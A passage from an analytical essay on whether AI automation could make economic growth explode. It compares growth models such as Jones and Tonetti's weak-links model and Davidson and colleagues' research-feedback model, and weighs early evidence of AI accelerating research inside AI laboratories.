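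A scarce input such as land doesn't necessarily prevent growth from accelerating. If a tenth of income goes to land, as in Kremer's alternative calculation, only a β above 10 would prevent acceleration, the same threshold as when population followed output.

Growth could rise much sooner if machine workers are cheap. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let investment add to both ordinary capital and AI workers. If people save 20% of output, growth exceeds 30% a year once the hardware for an AI that replaces one average American worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimate this cost at almost exactly $15,000, based on hardware prices and a best guess about how much computing a human brain does. By the same formula, if AI workers cost ten times as much, growth would be about 6% a year before depreciation. The cost estimate leaves out the robot bodies needed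 for physical work.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models machines taking over work gradually, with some tasks acting as weak links that hold back output. How much they hold it back depends on ε, the measure of substitution from Baumol's argument, applied here to tasks instead of goods and services. If ε is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for the lack of another.

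Suppose machines could perform some set of tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If those tasks account for a share x of total spending, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − x))^(ε/(1−ε))

The table applies this formula to three sets of tasks.

| Unlimited tasks | Share of spending | Output multiplied by, if ε is 0.3 | If ε is 0.5 | If ε is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
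| All cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an ε of 0.3, so unlimited free cognitive work would make the country only about a fifth richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% gain from a later article by Jones in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if ε is 0.2, which the blog Bayesian Investor attributes to a newer version of the model. But the gain grows without limit as ε approaches 1, so the value of ε matters at least as much as what AI can do.

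The history of computing is the best reason to believe in weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

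To forecast with the model, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

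Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1. The forecasts built on these figures illustrate how weak links work, but their dates deserve little confidence.

In the simulations, part of output pays for research, β is 3, and new ideas make machines better at every task. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two rates of machine improvement.

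If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

In the simulation, if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%. World output per person grew about 2.3% in 2026, so the simulated acceleration has not happened yet. If machine improvement sped up only now, income would presumably become infinite later than 2060.

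The two simulations differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of all the feedbacks into one number, Φ. When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, long-run growth per person is

Φn / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below 1. Above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the private-business version and 2.06 in the computer version. With population growth n at 1% a year, the private-business version eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after a very long time. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero. Even with most work automated, this version of the economy still suffers from a shortage of people, and the UN expects the world's population to be shrinking by 2084.

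### Which tasks will still need people

Jones and Tonetti expect people to do some kinds of work for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because general-purpose robots will be able to learn them. In the version of the simulations that Jones was presenting by mid-2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

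This objection is logically sound. Once no essential task needs people, the weak links between human and machine tasks disappear, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model whatever the value of ε. The disagreement is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Those tasks are mostly done on computers, and the extension to physical work is a prediction. But Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so their slow case reflects hardly any information about recent AI and shows what would happen if AI turned out to be ordinary automation.

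Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies several things the model leaves out. In the model, ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever task was holding output back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that investors can enlarge directly. Each omission probably makes the simulated acceleration too slow. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

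*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help programmers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

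In their model, growth would become explosive if machines took over only 13% of tasks in every sector, and automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's single-sector condition requires machines to take over about 63% of labour's tasks, since capital and technology contribute 0.62 and labour has an exponent of 0.6. The threshold is presumably lower here because the model treats computing separately, and progress in computing gets harder much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in producing goods and services.

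Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. Its output reaches infinity within six years. But both this result and the 13% threshold assume an ε of 1, which rules out weak links. Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links matter, but argue that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough to keep weak links from holding it back. They also note that explosive growth might take many decades to become visible in an economy just past the threshold.

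Their model and Jones and Tonetti's are therefore more alike than they appear from their headline numbers. Both contain a feedback loop that can make growth explode, and both allow weak links to slow it. The 13% figure describes an economy without weak links, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what happens when AI performs 13% of tasks in a real economy.

### What machines would change under each explanation

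If machines do all the work, growth can accelerate regardless of what ended the last acceleration. AI could therefore raise growth dramatically even if falling birth rates did little to end that acceleration, so such a rise would not by itself confirm the demographic explanation. Which explanation is right does affect what still limits growth once people are no longer scarce.

| Explanation | Would ending the shortage of people restore acceleration? | Limit that would remain |
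|---|---|---|
| Fewer births | Yes, once machines do nearly all work, because output again leads to more workers and researchers | Tasks that still need people |
| Harder ideas | Yes if machines do all work, but later if β is higher. Research alone is not enough at a β of 3 unless computing keeps getting cheaper | Experiments that take time and money, however many researchers there are |
| Services | Yes, if machines can do the slow services and buyers accept them | Services in which the buyer wants a person |
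| Energy | Only if other inputs can replace energy or its supply grows with output | Power for computers and robots |
| Regulation | Only where rules let firms use the machines and build what they need | Permits, and rules that require a person |
| End of catch-up | Not by bringing back postwar catch-up, but growth at the frontier could accelerate | Whatever keeps poor countries from adopting new methods |

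A permanent rise in β, which makes ideas harder to find, would matter less than it does today. If β went from 3 to 4, technology would grow a third as fast as the stock of machines instead of half as fast, and growth would still accelerate. Jones also raises a gloomier possibility. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept American growth from falling below 2%, and AI may be the latest invention to do so. That would be consistent with AI that helps people find ideas but doesn't replace people in most work.

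Automation would remove only part of the drag from services. Machines can teach a lesson or check an insurance claim, but they can't replace the players when an audience wants to watch people play. If such services made up 5% of spending and everything else became unlimited, output would rise 3.6-fold at an ε of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those services, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

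Energy would probably matter more than it has since the 1980s, because AI workers run on electricity. If firms can substitute other inputs for energy fairly easily, even a fixed energy supply would barely weaken the feedback. If they can't substitute at all, output can't grow faster than the combined growth rates of energy supply and energy efficiency. With supply growing 3% a year and the energy needed per dollar of output falling 1.9% a year, as it did in America after 1973, growth would be limited to about 5% a year.

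Erdil and Besiroglu think that government restrictions on AI could prevent explosive growth. But they doubt that the restrictions would last, because governments would have to coordinate worldwide and control many developers while training became cheaper and the rewards for using AI grew. Ordinary rules, such as those on building, may limit growth for longer. Robots that can build a house in a week won't help much where neighbours can block it for ten years, and the same rules could delay the factories and data centres that firms need.

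Catch-up growth in western Europe ended as it ran out of American methods to copy. A shortage of people had little to do with it, and AI cannot create a second backlog of such methods. Poor countries still have plenty to copy, and AI might help them if it can supply skills they lack. But AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries if investment goes mainly to those with more capital and reliable electricity.

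### Speed inside the laboratories

AI companies are the first place this kind of loop could appear, and the evidence from them is mixed. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after seeing some of the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

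Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The companies measure progress differently, so their reports may conflict less than they seem to.

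Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, that isn't yet evidence of an accelerating loop, because a useful new tool can double the pace once and leave it there. In an accelerating loop, each improvement would have to speed up the next without a matching rise in spending. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. This growth makes it hard to tell how much of the progress comes from better AI researchers and how much from more hardware.

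Faster AI research also affects GWP only through what other people and firms can do with the results. AI scores on well-specified tasks can rise quickly while firms still need people to decide what to make and take responsibility for it. With an ε of 0.3, even unlimited free software would raise output only once, by about 1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) finds that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would change the economy, and much less because they disagree about how quickly it will arrive. More data on progress inside laboratories would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

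Spending on AI already raises GWP, since building data centres counts as output, and the OECD gives the investment boom as one reason for its higher 2026 forecast. But outside investors can fund such a boom for years before AI produces anything of equal value. The loop that could restore acceleration requires additional output from the use of AI, which should first appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use AI rather than make it.
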